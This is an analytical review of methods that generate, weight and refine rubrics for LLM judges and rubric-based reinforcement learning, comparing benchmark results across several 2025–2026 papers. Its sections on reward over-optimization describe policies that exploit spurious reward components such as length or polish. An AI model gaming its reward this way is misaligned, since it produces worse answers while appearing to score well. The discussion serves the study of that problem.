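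| Criterion | α | w | a | b | Better | z | α·w·z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps follow a logical order | 0.5 | 1.0 | pass | fail | a | +1.25 | +0.625 |
| Covers the topic in detail | 0.3 | 1.2 | fail | pass | b | −1.25 | −0.450 |
| Has a friendly tone | 0.2 | 0.5 | pass | pass | b | −0.25 | −0.025 |

The margin is 0.625 − 0.450 − 0.025 = 0.15, so the sensible tour wins. If all three criteria counted equally, the sum of the z values would be −0.25 and the overcrowded tour would win.

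Training adjusts the selector and the weights to reduce log(1 + e^(−F)), where a is the preferred response, plus a penalty for selecting near-duplicate criteria. Every pair has some influence on training under this loss, so the method only loosely resembles a support vector machine. The method then concentrates on pairs with a margin of 0.2 or less, which the bank gets wrong or barely gets right and which would include the walking-tour pair.

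For each of these hard pairs, a model writes near-misses, which are responses that look plausible but are worse than the preferred one in at least one important way. From the near-misses and the original rejected response, the method takes the one with the lowest margin, adds it to the training data, and prompts for new criteria that expose its faults. Choosing the lowest margin finds faults that the bank's criteria miss, but it also favors any "near-miss" that is actually as good as the preferred response.

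Finally, pruning removes a criterion unless it has a large enough weight, the selector uses it often enough, or it covers enough hard pairs. It also removes near-duplicates. After three rounds the bank is fixed. For a new prompt, the method chooses six criteria before the judge sees any response.

On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% with the bank, 83.1% with human rubrics and 59.0% with self-generated ones. Changing one part of the method at a time lowered the score as follows:

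| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 82.8 |
| No penalty for near-duplicates | 81.1 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 79.7 |
| No near-misses | 79.0 |
| New criteria from all pairs, not just hard ones | 77.6 |
| Criteria describe good responses instead of contrasting two | 73.5 |
| The six selected criteria count equally | 64.3 |

The learned weights appear to matter most in *Support Vector Rubrics*, whose equal-weight version scores 18 points lower. This is surprising because Clifford and colleagues found that learned rules for combining principles did no better than a majority vote. Their rules didn't select different principles for each prompt, as *Support Vector Rubrics* does, but that selection can't explain the 18-point drop because the equal-weight version keeps it.

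The bank also worked with four judges that played no part in its training:

| Judge | Accuracy with the bank (%) | Gain over no rubric | Gain over self-generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | +22.1 | +23.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3 | +24.2 | +28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.2 | +23.7 | +15.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 82.4 | +18.7 | +24.8 |

Judges with similar accuracy may still read the criteria differently. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B could score 82.8% and 82.4% while disagreeing on up to 35% of pairs. Clifford and colleagues found that when two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favored about 73% of the time, compared with 81% for the same model asked twice.

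### Has the gap closed?

The bank nearly matches human rubrics on RubricBench's overall score. It is slightly better on chat (81.8% against 80.6%) and clearly worse on safety (83.8% against 92.5%). The overall gap may be a little larger than reported, because the human rubrics' scores in the five subject areas average about 84.0%, rather than the reported 83.1%.

The bank is as accurate as the human criteria, but it gets its score in a largely different way. The two lead to different choices on 26.8% of pairs, close to the rate of about 28% expected if their errors were unrelated. In one prompt, a user asks for a polished version of a self-introduction. The bank's criteria on bullet points and coherence favor a list of suggestions, while the human rubric requires the revised text. In another, a user pastes 29 unlabeled numbers. The human rubric rewards asking what they mean, but the bank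 favors a confident calculation.

The comparison may also depend on how the judge reaches its verdict. A formula adds up the results across criteria when the bank is used, but the judge seems to make the final choice itself when given human rubrics. In one Python example, the responses tied on six human criteria and A did slightly better on the seventh, yet the judge picked B. GPT-4o-mini reached 80.3% with the bank, well above its 73.4% with human rubrics in the original RubricBench study, so a weak judge may gain a lot when a formula combines the results. Applying the same formula to the human criteria would show how much of the bank's score comes from its criteria.

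Another concern is that the training data include HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. *Support Vector Rubrics* removed the 4.86% of training examples that shared a run of 13 words with any of its test benchmarks. This should catch copied prompts and responses, but it would miss similar requests and leave in the effects of the labelers' habits. Separate results for RubricBench's other sources would show how much any remaining overlap raised the score.

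RubricBench favors pairs whose worse answer is longer or more polished, so criteria that penalize unrequested material will do well on it, even if they would be less useful elsewhere. On three general benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench), GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without rubrics, 78.5% with self-generated rubrics, and 87.2% with the bank. On these benchmarks, the bank avoids the harm that self-generated rubrics do, but it is barely better than using no rubric.

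That average also hides large differences:

| Test | No rubric | Bank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following (RewardBench 2) | 67.5 | 81.9 | +14.4 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 76.6 | 80.6 | +4.0 |
| Hard pairs (RM-Bench) | 81.8 | 83.9 | +2.1 |
| Safety (RewardBench) | 91.4 | 82.8 | −8.6 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 83.3 | 72.4 | −10.9 |

Without the instruction-following test, the bank would average about one point lower than using no rubric. In the hard pairs in RM-Bench, as in RubricBench, the worse answer has a more polished style. The bank removed 12% of the judge's errors on those pairs, compared with 62% on RubricBench. These figures would probably be closer if the bank had helped the judge look past style in general.

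Some details of the method are hard to reconcile. With one criterion per prompt, the bank scored 81.5%, more than Gemini-3-Flash's 75.4% with two random human criteria. The selector also often finds fewer than six criteria with a weight above zero, and the method fills the remaining places with criteria that each get a weight of 1. In the worked example, the largest learned weight, α·w, is 0.5, so a filler would count at least twice as much as any learned criterion. Real learned weights are probably of similar size, since the average margin in training was only 0.43. The fillers should then push the result toward an equal vote, yet the version with equal weights scored 18 points lower.

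The record of which criteria the selector chose is also puzzling. It lists 45,693 selections on RubricBench, but six for each of 1,147 prompts would make only 6,882. Criteria about code account for 32 of the selections and criteria about science for 2, although those subjects make up nearly half of the benchmark. With the bank, the judge therefore scored 82–83% on code and science using almost entirely criteria from other areas, such as general quality and safety. The same judge scored 59–64% with rubrics it wrote for each question, and a general criterion such as accuracy seems unlikely to explain a difference of about 20 points.

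These doubts make independent replication important, but no other group appears to have published a test of the bank. *Rubrics on Trial* (July 2026) compares its method with eight others, and Tkachenko and colleagues compare theirs with several in October, but neither includes *Support Vector Rubrics*. No later method has come close to the bank's result on RubricBench. For example, Liu and Wang's generator scored 52.7% on chat and 61.0% on instruction following before reinforcement learning, while the bank scored 81.8% and 85.5%.

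Nobody has reported training a policy with the bank. Its criteria depend only on the prompt, so the same criteria could be used to score every response in a GRPO group. The version that scores each response separately kept most of the accuracy, but its 79.7% was measured on existing pairs, not on responses from a model that is learning to satisfy the criteria.

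## Using other models' answers to separate excellent from good

As a policy improves, more of its answers are of the kind that the rubric rates highest, so mistakes in ranking those answers matter more. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue in *Chasing the Tail* (first released in September 2025 and published at a conference in 2026) that a rubric used for training must above all separate excellent answers from merely good ones. To write such a rubric, they show answers from models stronger than the policy to the generator.

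### Reward over-optimization

This approach is meant to reduce reward over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising after the real quality of the answers has started to fall. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect for ordinary reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments would have required a very large number of labels, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model instead and compared its scores with those of the proxy, the model that supplied the reward. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't measurably improve the gold score it reached at a given distance from that point.

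Rubric rewards have the same problem. In a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

### Which ranking errors matter

Zhang and colleagues start from the usual goal of such training: a high average reward, minus β times the policy's distance from the starting model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A small β lets the policy move a long way. The policy that best achieves this goal is

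$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the starting model and r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x. In this picture, training only reweights answers that the starting model could already give, and the weight grows exponentially with the reward.

They then make two assumptions. The first is that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so an answer of quality 0.8 beats 80% of them. This is mild, because a win rate depends only on the order of the answers. The second is that the reward reorders true quality. An answer of quality q earns f(q), where f may shuffle the values between 0 and 1 but must leave them evenly spread. The trained policy's win rate against the starting model is then

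$$W=\int_0^1 p(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad p(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

Here u is a reward, f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the answers that earn it, and p(u) is the proportion of the trained policy's answers that earn it. Since p(u) doesn't depend on f, neither does the policy's distance from the starting model. With the same β, a good and a bad reward function move the policy equally far, and only the quality of its final answers differs.

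With β = 0.1, about 99% of the trained policy's answers earn a reward above 0.5, and 63% earn more than 0.9. If the reward ranks every answer correctly, the win rate is 0.900. If it reverses the top half, so that the best answer earns 0.5 and the median answer earns 1, the win rate drops to 0.595. Reversing the bottom half instead lowers it only to 0.898, because the policy rarely produces answers from that half.

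The formula gives these win rates for other errors and other values of β:

| Part of the ranking reversed | β = 0.2 (distance 0.65) | β = 0.1 (distance 1.30) | β = 0.01 (distance 3.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.807 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Bottom half | 0.792 | 0.898 | 0.990 |
| Top half | 0.632 | 0.595 | 0.510 |
| Bottom nine tenths | 0.493 | 0.642 | 0.990 |
| Top tenth | 0.803 | 0.890 | 0.910 |

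With the top half reversed, the win rate shows the pattern of over-optimization. As β shrinks, it rises from 0.5 to about 0.63 and then falls back toward 0.5, while the reward keeps increasing.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among the top answers, and that ranking the best answers correctly is enough for effective training. The last two rows of the table show that this conclusion depends on how far training goes. At β = 0.1, reversing the top tenth lowers performance by one point, while reversing everything below it lowers performance by 26. The top tenth matters more only when the policy moves much further from its starting point.

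### What the assumptions exclude

Requiring f to keep the rewards evenly spread rules out ties, which rubrics often produce. Suppose a rubric ranks the bottom half of answers correctly but gives every answer in the top half full marks. Training can move the policy into the top half but can't teach it to prefer some answers there over others, so the win rate approaches 0.75 and stays there. Ties among the best answers therefore limit the gain but don't cause the later decline.

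The second assumption also excludes the most familiar kind of reward hacking. If the reward depends only on true quality, two equally good answers must earn the same, even if one is longer or better formatted. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) instead models a faulty reward as

$$r=\alpha\,q+(1-\alpha)\,s$$

where q is the chance that an answer is truly acceptable and s is a spurious component. It gives an example in which training on such a reward lowers the rate of acceptable answers, although the reward looked predictive on the training data. A policy that learns to raise s can do so among mediocre answers as well as excellent ones.

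Finally, the formula describes a policy that has fully optimized its goal, and a training run may stop well short of that. The theorem is a good reason to care about accuracy at the top of the scale, but experiments would have to show whether errors there are the usual reason training with rubrics goes wrong.

### Why the answers come from other models

The policy can't supply many excellent answers itself, but stronger models can produce good ones on demand. Getting an answer from the best 1% of the policy's output takes about 100 samples on average, and someone still has to recognize it. Even the policy's best answers may not be very good. The starting model in these experiments, Qwen3-8B-Base, beat the comparison model on only 10.8% of health questions.

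Ordinary reward models have trouble learning from such off-policy answers, because they may pick up the stronger model's habits of layout and phrasing, which have little to do with quality in the policy's own answers. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on three sets of health pairs, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better response in each pair, and then trained a policy with each reward model:

| Source of both responses in a pair | Win rate (%) | HealthBench score |
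|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base (on-policy) | 26.8 | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (off-policy) | 22.4 | 0.280 |
| Both sets combined | 30.7 | 0.303 |

Using only Gemini's answers made the policy worse. Adding them to the on-policy pairs raised the win rate by four points but did not change the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues infer that the extra pairs taught the reward model superficial features that a judge model favors. This is plausible, but the combined set was also twice as large, and the experiment used only 5,000 off-policy pairs. They acknowledge that others have trained successful reward models on off-policy answers, using up to 20 million samples.

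A rubric restricts what the reward can depend on. If the generator is given two Gemini answers and writes that a response should call for urgent imaging, the judge can apply that test to the policy's answer whatever its format. But this protection depends on which criteria the generator writes. One criterion in their health rubrics asks for a logical layout with the diagnosis, reasoning and disclaimers clearly separated, which is partly a matter of style. Strong answers may also differ in ways that the policy's own answers never do, which is the main argument for using on-policy responses instead.

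### The refinement loop

The method starts with a pool of answers to each prompt and proceeds as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt alone, with weights from 1 to 3. Its instructions suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a model should fail half of the criteria.
2. A judge scores every answer in the pool with the current rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 receives the two highest-scoring answers, along with the prompt and the rubric. It looks for what distinguishes them and revises the rubric, which can mean adding, rewriting, splitting or deleting criteria.
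4. The judge scores the pool again with the new rubric, and the process repeats.

Because the comparisons always use the top two answers, a few rounds are enough to refine the rubric for the best answers, where Zhang and colleagues expect errors to do the most harm.

In the earlier example of the girl with an infected clot behind the eyes, GPT-4.1 broke the tie by adding criteria on urgent imaging and nearby nerves. The revision raised the maximum score from 20 points to 27, but those two criteria account for only three of the seven new points. Another point is for recommending antibiotics, which both answers did. The other three are for avoiding an incorrect primary diagnosis, which nearly repeats the existing criterion for naming the right one. The answer without imaging now scores 22/27, so any other candidate with a higher score would replace it in the next comparison.

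Unlike the generator in *OpenRubrics*, GPT-4.1 receives no label marking the better answer, so it has to infer which differences matter. The loop also never checks whether a new criterion favors the better response, whereas later systems such as Rubricon test criteria on sample responses before keeping them. The imaging criterion is medically sensible, but the user asked only for the likely diagnosis. For a different prompt, about a sewer worker with fever and jaundice, the rubric instead rewards an answer that sticks to the diagnostic test and omits unrelated treatment details.

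A criterion may be unnecessary even if only the better answer meets it. *Rubrics on Trial* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about which number is prime. The proposed criterion is that the response check the options in at least two separate steps. One answer works through the factors in two steps, and an edited version that fails the criterion gives only the letter. A judge prefers the first because it explains the choice. But a third answer justifies the same choice in a single sentence, and splitting that sentence into two steps doesn't improve it. The criterion separated the first two answers only because the edit removed the whole explanation along with the steps.

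Two strong answers written independently are less likely to differ in such an artificial way, but they usually differ in several ways, so GPT-4.1 may write a criterion about a difference that isn't the reason one answer is better.

### Results of training

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 prompts from each of three collections, two general and one medical, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They compared four kinds of refinement with the initial rubrics. A "good" pair of answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a "great" pair from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the most diverse pool, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from 16 leading models.

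The win rates below are against Qwen3-8B, a stronger relative of the starting model, on 1,000 new prompts per collection. GPT-4.1 chose the winners. LMArena is a collection of user prompts from a public site for comparing models, and Zhang and colleagues selected the other general set by hand.

| Training method | Selected prompts (%) | LMArena (%) | Health (%) | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
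| None | 5.2 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 0.172 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.9 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 0.300 |
| Prompt-only rubrics | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 0.335 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 0.351 |

In health, refinement raised the win rate from 21.7% to 34.4%. Prompt-only rubrics did worse there than both supervised fine-tuning on example answers and a reward model trained on the policy's own responses. Rubrics refined with one pair of great answers roughly matched both. The gains on general prompts were smaller, at 8.4 and 5.4 points.

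The evidence that better answers help is stronger than the evidence that more diverse ones do. Replacing four great pairs with four diverse ones raised the three win rates by 1.0, 0.4 and 3.0 points, but with 1,000 prompts per test, differences of that size could be due to chance. The HealthBench score also rose. But the diverse pool drew on other strong models, including GPT-5 and o3, so some of the improvement may come from better answers rather than variety.

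Refining rubrics repeatedly on diverse answers also delayed but did not prevent over-optimization of the reward. In a longer run on health prompts, training rewards rose at similar rates with all the rubrics. The win rate fell rapidly after about 60 steps with the initial rubrics or those refined on a single pair, but only began to decline after about 160 steps with those refined repeatedly on diverse answers.

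### Did the rubrics get better at the top?

To test their explanation, Zhang and colleagues also compared the refined rubrics' choices with GPT-4.1's preferences. Prompt-only rubrics had done much worse on strong answers in the same comparison. The strong answers came from Qwen3-8B and the weak ones from Qwen3-8B-Base. Each rubric's choice was the majority of five gradings, and ties counted as errors.

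| Rubrics | Strong answers (%) | Weak answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 |

Four rounds of refinement raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points on strong answers and by 3 to 4 points on weak ones. A single great pair helped almost only with strong answers, while a single good pair helped about equally with both. These results fit the theory. But the diverse rubrics produced the best policy even though they were slightly less accurate on strong answers than the rubrics from four Gemini pairs, so accuracy on strong answers can't be the whole explanation.

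Even after refinement, the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on less than half of the strong pairs, though they may have scored some of the others as ties. Ties would harm training less than wrong rankings, which push the policy toward worse answers. The early fall in the win rate suggests that the initial rubrics misranked strong answers or rewarded features unrelated to quality, rather than only producing ties.

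Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 list how the refined health rubrics differed from the initial ones, and sorted the changes into 21 types. They report that good pairs led to basic corrections and great pairs to more sophisticated changes, but the difference is modest. Great pairs accounted for 56% of the changes that split a complex criterion and 55% of those that tightened standards of evidence. The most common change, 17% of the total, was to require an explicit statement or justification, which a policy can often supply by writing more. This change came almost equally from both kinds of pair.

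### GPT-4.1 as both author and judge

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the preferences used as the true ranking, and chose the winners after training. Zhang and colleagues used one model for all three tasks because they wanted to measure the effect of the candidate answers, which disagreements between a rubric writer and a different judge could have obscured.

GPT-4.1 wrote all the rubrics, which makes the comparison between them cleaner. However, refinement may have worked partly by adding more of GPT-4.1's own preferences to each rubric. Each round gives the model another chance to write those preferences into the criteria, and a policy trained on them should then score higher when GPT-4.1 is also the judge.

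HealthBench provides a partial check because physicians wrote its criteria, although a model still decides whether each response meets them. The score rose from 0.300 with prompt-only rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. A higher win rate does not guarantee a higher HealthBench score. The reward model trained on both sets of pairs reached a win rate of 30.7% with no gain on HealthBench, while rubrics from four great pairs gave a similar win rate, 31.4%, and a clearly higher HealthBench score of 0.335. So at least some of the improvement in health reflects more than GPT-4.1's preferences.

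### Tests by other researchers

*Rubrics on Trial* and *RubricArmor*, which share a lead author, both include the refinement loop as a baseline for their own methods. They used newer generators than GPT-4.1 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite), gave all criteria equal weight, and trained three small Qwen models on about 2,000 general prompts. GPT-4.1 judged the trained models in both. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval after a correction for length:

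| Policy | Test | Before training | Prompt-only rubrics | Refined rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | *Rubrics on Trial* | 16.7 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | *RubricArmor* | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *Rubrics on Trial* | 29.1 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *RubricArmor* | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | *Rubrics on Trial* | 40.2 | 42.2 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | *RubricArmor* | 40.0 | 41.7 | 41.9 |

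Refined rubrics beat prompt-only ones in all six comparisons, but by only 2.1 points on average, and the advantage for the same policy varied a lot between the two tests. They also beat prompt-only rubrics every time on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. These policies had not trained specifically on medical prompts, so one would expect smaller gains there than Zhang and colleagues found.

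The gains look much larger without the length correction. In *RubricArmor*, training Qwen2.5-7B with refined rubrics raised its win rate by 12.3 points before the correction and 3.0 after. In *Rubrics on Trial*, the figures were 18.6 and 6.7. The correction shrank the gain from prompt-only rubrics by about the same proportion, so refinement seems to amplify an existing reward for length rather than introduce one.

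Both tests also measured pair accuracy on nine sets of existing responses, with half credit for ties. Refinement raised the average from 71.1% to 76.0% in *Rubrics on Trial* and from 70.1% to 74.0% in *RubricArmor*. Almost all the improvement came from four sets that test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, where accuracy rose by nearly 10 points on average in each test. On the other five, which cover chat, code and safety, the average change was +1.1 points in one test and −0.6 in the other.

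This pattern suggests a simpler explanation for part of the method's success. Two strong models' answers to a mathematics question usually contain the correct result, and the generator can write it into the rubric, much as it would with a reference answer. This helps a judge tell right answers from wrong ones. On chat prompts, where telling an excellent answer from a good one depends more on judgment, the refined rubrics were no more accurate than the prompt-only ones.

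## Testing criteria on sample responses, then adding, splitting and removing them

Zhang and colleagues' refinement loop never checks whether a new criterion favors the better answer. Later methods check this without human labels. They score sample responses from a stronger and a weaker model on every criterion, and discard any criterion on which the weaker model does better.

Shen and colleagues, at Meta, published one of these methods, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), in February 2026. It has five steps:

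1. A generator reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes a first rubric.
2. If more than two of the eight responses pass a criterion, the generator proposes two narrower ones.
3. A filter discards criteria that favor the output of Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, over GPT-4o's.
4. A language model discards a new criterion if existing ones already cover about 70% of its meaning, or if it contradicts one of them.
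5. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

Most sensible plans for the walking tour avoid stairs, so the generator would split the criterion about stairs, perhaps into one that requires a step-free entrance at each stop and another that requires an elevator wherever the route changes level. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 within three rounds.

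### One requirement counted twice

Splitting criteria tends to produce overlapping ones, and a sum of verdicts then counts the same requirement more than once. Shen and colleagues derive a limit on how often a rubric picks the wrong response. In the simplest case, all m criteria have equal weight, each leans toward the better response by an average of μ with noise of variance σ², and the noise in any two criteria has correlation ρ. Then

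$$P(\text{wrong})\ \le\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

The last fraction is the effective number of independent criteria. If ρ is 0, it equals m, and every additional criterion helps. If ρ is 0.3, 20 criteria are equivalent to only 3 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 3.3.

RRD's remedy is to give correlated criteria less weight:

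$$w\ \propto\ \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf 1$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and **1** is a column of ones. Two equally variable criteria with correlation ρ, unrelated to the rest, each get a weight of 1/√(1+ρ) instead of 1. Suppose the first two criteria below have a correlation of 0.8:

| Criterion | Tour X | Tour Y | Equal weights | RRD weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stops follow an order that avoids doubling back | pass | fail | 1 | 0.75 |
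| The route does not cross the same district twice | pass | fail | 1 | 0.75 |
| The plan includes rest breaks | fail | pass | 1 | 1 |
| The route avoids stairs | fail | pass | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, tours X and Y both score 2 points, although X meets one real requirement and Y meets two. With the RRD weights, Y scores 2 and X scores 1.49.

The correction is only partial. If the first two criteria were exact copies, each would have a weight of 0.71, so the pair would still count 1.41 times as much as a single criterion. Weights proportional to Σ⁻¹**1** would make the pair count as much as one criterion, and would also minimize the error bound if all the criteria were equally informative. Shen and colleagues use the milder correction because they don't know how informative each criterion is.

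The correlations also come from unlabeled responses. Two criteria may correlate because they repeat each other or because each is a good sign of quality, and the formula reduces their weights in both cases.

### How well recursive decomposition works

Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on JudgeBench, which has 350 hard pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and on PPE, which has about 10,200 human preferences from a public site for comparing chatbots. The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the responses.

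| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| From the prompt and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues' loop | 67.6 | 66.4 | 56.9 | 66.3 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights chosen by the generator | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
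| RRD, correlation-based weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Only RRD beat the no-rubric baseline in all four columns. Correlation-based weights scored 2.5 to 3.7 points higher than equal weights, but only about 1 point higher than weights the generator assigned.

Gemini's answers account for 11 of the 17.7 points that GPT-4o gained on JudgeBench over using no rubric, since accuracy was 62.3% when all the samples came from GPT-4o. Most JudgeBench questions have a right answer, and a stronger model's responses probably help the generator find it. PPE is better evidence that splitting and filtering themselves help, because on PPE sample responses alone made GPT-4o worse than it was without a rubric.

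One published rubric from PPE shows how splitting can go wrong. The user wants a sales email for a website-speed service, as short as possible. The initial rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on needless technical detail. The final one has 30, which ask for an analogy, a case study, statistics, dollar figures, an outline of the process and the specific technologies used. It has no word limit, only a vague criterion about concise language. An email that met most of these criteria would break the user's main instruction, which was to keep it short. Two of the criteria also reward a mention of search rankings, a duplicate that the overlap filter missed.

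If many refined rubrics reward added content in this way, some of the gain on PPE may come from the site's visitors preferring fuller answers. RRD scores much lower on RubricBench, where the longer answer in a pair is often worse. Tkachenko and colleagues measured 58.7% there, with a newer generator.

Shen and colleagues also trained two small models on 4,000 everyday prompts, with GPT-4o writing the rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B as judge. The reward rose by up to 160% with RRD and by 10–20% with older rubrics. These percentages are hard to compare, because a stricter rubric starts from a lower score. Benchmarks with their own criteria give a fairer comparison:

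| Reward | Qwen3-4B, BiGGen Bench | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B, BiGGen Bench | Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 55.9 | 67.0 | 37.1 |
| Rubrics from sample responses | 79.2 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 47.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues' loop | 78.6 | 58.7 | 67.3 | 47.5 |
| RRD | 82.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

RRD produced the best model each time, beating the next best of these by 1.8 to 3.8 points. That margin is far smaller than one would expect from the reward curves.

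### Merging several models' criteria and making them harder

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) improved rubrics mainly by adding to them. The team, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, built a collection of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following.

In Li and colleagues' method, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each write a rubric from the prompt, a reference response and a list of principles for good criteria. A model then merges the rubrics, reads two responses that scored highly, and writes stricter criteria meant to separate them, much as in Zhang and colleagues' loop. For example, "Is the code correct?" might be replaced with a requirement that the code handle an edge case in time proportional to the input's size. No step tests whether a stricter criterion favors the better response, or whether the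 user needs what it requires.

The merging is deliberately limited to criteria with identical meanings, so "the code compiles" and "the code compiles without warnings" both stay. A program that doesn't compile therefore loses points twice. RRD's overlap filter would probably reject one of the two. Medical and writing prompts end up with more than 30 criteria on average.

Li and colleagues compared their rubrics with earlier synthetic ones by writing new rubrics for the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 47.7 on HealthBench after training with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. On ResearchQA, the score rose from 76.7 to 82.5.

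The new rubrics also came from much newer models, since GPT-4o had written the original medical ones. A second experiment suggests that this explains most of the rise. It trained the same base model on rubrics from successive stages of the method, and tested it on HealthBench and on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone, with a simple instruction | 60.9 | 71.7 |
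| With principles and a reference response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Merged from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With stricter criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

GPT-5.1 with a simple instruction already reached 60.9, and the three stages together added 5.3 points. The two experiments probably used different questions, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Penalties may explain a little more of the gap. The original rubrics contain them, and when Li and colleagues added penalties to their own rubrics, the HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 63.2.

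Their best model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 69.3 on HealthBench, up from 22.8 before training. OpenAI had reported 67.2 for GPT-5. The smaller model first learned from GPT-5.1's highest-scoring answers and then trained on medical rubrics alone, so the result shows how much specialized training can improve a model on one benchmark, but not that the model is a better general assistant than GPT-5.

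### Rubricon

Rubricon, which Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI released in October 2026, selects, adds and removes criteria. In their main tests, GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics and five strong responses per prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote three weak ones. GPT-5 mini judged each response three times on each criterion.

Rubricon first writes five separate drafts and keeps the one whose criteria have the highest average strong–weak edge. It then adds criteria in four ways:

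- **Gap fill** takes criteria from the four rejected drafts if they cover something that the chosen draft lacks.
- **Prompt coverage** breaks the prompt into its explicit demands and writes a criterion for any that the rubric doesn't fully check.
- **Negative probing** has the model write the weakest plausible response that still passes every criterion. A reviewer that sees only the prompt and this response lists its defects, and the model turns those that the rubric missed into criteria.
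- **Completeness probing** does the same with a response meant to be excellent, and the reviewer lists what is still missing.

One prompt is about whether lidocaine, a local anesthetic, is available in a Nigerian village. Negative probing added a criterion on whether the response says that untrained people shouldn't inject lidocaine even if a pharmacy sells it. Completeness probing added one on whether the response names a kind of clinic found in rural Nigeria.

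The last stage removes any criterion whose edge is below −0.10 and any that a language model flags as "shallow", meaning that an evasive answer could pass it. The adding and removing steps then run a second time.

To measure quality, Tkachenko and colleagues had eight newer or different models answer each prompt and ranked the answers twice, by the generated rubric and by an expert's. The table gives the average rank correlation over four benchmarks with expert rubrics:

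| Stage | Criteria per rubric | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five drafts | 20.6 | 0.359 |
| Selected draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Gap fill | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Prompt coverage | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Negative probing | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Completeness probing | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Removal | 26.7 | 0.408 |
| Second round of additions | 35.6 | 0.400 |
| Second removal | 32.3 | 0.428 |

The most useful addition was negative probing, which looks for bad answers that the rubric would accept. Checking the prompt's explicit demands added nothing, perhaps because the drafts already covered them. Choosing a draft by its edge barely helped. GPT-5.1 is much stronger than Llama 3.1 8B, so a high average edge may only show that a draft separates good answers from poor ones. Most of the eight test models are strong, so the rubric also has to distinguish between good answers.

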